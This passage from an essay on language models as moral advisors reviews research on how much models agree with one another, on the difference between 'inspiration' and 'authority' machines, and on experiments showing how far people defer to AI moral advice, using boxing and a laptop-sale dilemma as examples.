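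Some evidence suggests that models resemble one another on moral questions too. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts, compared with 88% for the human annotators. The difference was larger for the reasons they gave. In everyday cases, the overlap between the principles cited, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for the models and 0.42 for the people. The models would also agree if they were all right, but similar training is an obvious alternative explanation. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text and similar training objectives and fine-tuning.

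Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement, because it is a sign that the question is hard or that the user's wording affected the answer. She would get a better second opinion on boxing from someone who learned about it in another way, such as a nurse on a dementia ward.

### Jobs that do not require an expert

A model can be useful without being an expert on the whole question, because it can report what practitioners say, such as how retired fighters describe sparring with a headache. This largely avoids the credentials problem, because anyone can compare the report with interviews or a survey. The main danger is that the model makes a varied group sound unanimous. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with global surveys and found that the models understated how much moral views differ between cultures. A user should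 therefore ask who said what and who disagreed.

A model can also check whether a user's views are consistent. A user might want to ban boxing because of brain injuries but enjoy watching mixed martial arts. The model could point out that the World Medical Association applies its recommendations to both, and the user can then consider whether she has a good reason to treat them differently. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' moral judgements change with the language of the prompt and the persona they adopt, and that their preferences are often more extreme than people's. This makes a model's verdicts a poor standard for judging anyone else's consistency. These flaws matter less when the model only has to compare two things the user has said.

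Finally, a model can supply arguments. An argument's quality doesn't depend on how good a judge the model is, so the user can assess it without knowing the model's *r*, but she can't assess arguments the model left out.

### Inspiring and commanding

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, think artificial moral advisors should be "inspiration machines", which help users work out what to do, rather than "authority machines", which tell them what to do. In one of their examples, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining or point to the window. She learns the same thing either way, but her knowledge depends on his being trustworthy only if he tells her.

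They want advisors to improve people's motives as well as their actions. Someone who has only followed an app's instructions is no better a moral agent when the app stops working, and may be worse for lack of practice. They also cite Hills, Howell and Fileva's objections to moral deference.

Landes and colleagues' account also weakens the demand for acquaintance, because a source of inspiration doesn't have to know anything. In their example, Rahij often jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her latest paper, and one day the joke prompts her to check and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a model that has never been hit could ask a promoter whether he would let his own son take a certain fight, and the promoter would have to answer from what he knows. But this only works if he takes the question seriously, and they point out that Sonja has more reason to check her work when a colleague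 trained in statistics raises the same doubt.

Others have wanted advisors with more authority. Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that machines would become so much better than people at moral reasoning that we should let them replace us. James Gips had suggested more modestly that impartial machines could guide human decisions. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an advisor that applies values chosen by the user and warns her when something may be impairing her judgement. Landes and colleagues object that such an advisor leaves the user's values unexamined, so a promoter who ranked profit first would just get better at pursuing it.

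They prefer the "Socratic" advisor that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It would provide relevant facts, clarify concepts, point out contradictions and biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision, but the user would make it.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues doubt in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) that such an advisor would be neutral. Its emphasis on logical rigour may favour the view that moral judgements are beliefs and leave too little room for emotion. A mother who can't bear to watch her son spar may have noticed something she can't yet turn into an argument. Giubilini and colleagues also think that people's values change with experience and often show more clearly in what they do than in what they say about themselves. They propose a model adapted to a person's writing and past decisions to help her see what she values, though they admit that it may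 not be technically feasible. Landes and colleagues welcome the idea as another way to encourage reflection. But a model built from a young boxer's messages might only repeat the outlook of his gym.

A more basic objection is that getting the right answer sometimes matters more than moral growth. If a boy with concussion is due to spar tonight, his mother needs to know that he should stay at home. An inspiration machine could help her by stating the medical danger. Few people object to deferring on medical facts, and the moral conclusion is easy once she knows them. The machine would be less help to someone like Peter in Jones's example, who needed to take someone's word.

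### When people defer to a model

An inspiration machine works only if people think about its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether they do, using everyday dilemmas in three experiments with people in the UK. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

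In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to their answers.

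The second experiment tested whether an advisor's record mattered. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems, read its advice on the dilemma, and answered the dilemma again. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to give useless advice on the other problems. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated this version at −33 and the good version at 38. Both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, and people followed it to about the same extent. By the odds rule, a source with such a poor record should have moved them much less, unless the reasons it gave were persuading them.

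The third experiment, with 663 people, separated the effect of the reasons from that of the recommendation. Everyone first used the good version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice about the dilemma. The advice came with good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation with only the restatement made answers about 7 points more selfish, and good reasons had no detectably greater effect. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution.

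Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, and stop deferring when they see an obvious fault. Participants who read good reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who read none, but their answers moved no further than the others' did. Landes and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice about a life-or-death dilemma made the advice no more persuasive.

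The result may depend on the kind of dilemma. People already know why a man might prefer $300 to $200, so they learned little from the good reasons. A reader who didn't know that a second blow soon after a concussion is especially dangerous might respond much more strongly to being told.

Still, the experiments are a problem for the idea that a model can safely supply arguments for users to assess. If it also gives a recommendation, that may persuade users more than the arguments do. A user could write down her own view first, then ask for the best arguments on each side and tell the model not to choose between them. The experiments did not test whether this would make people rely more on the arguments.
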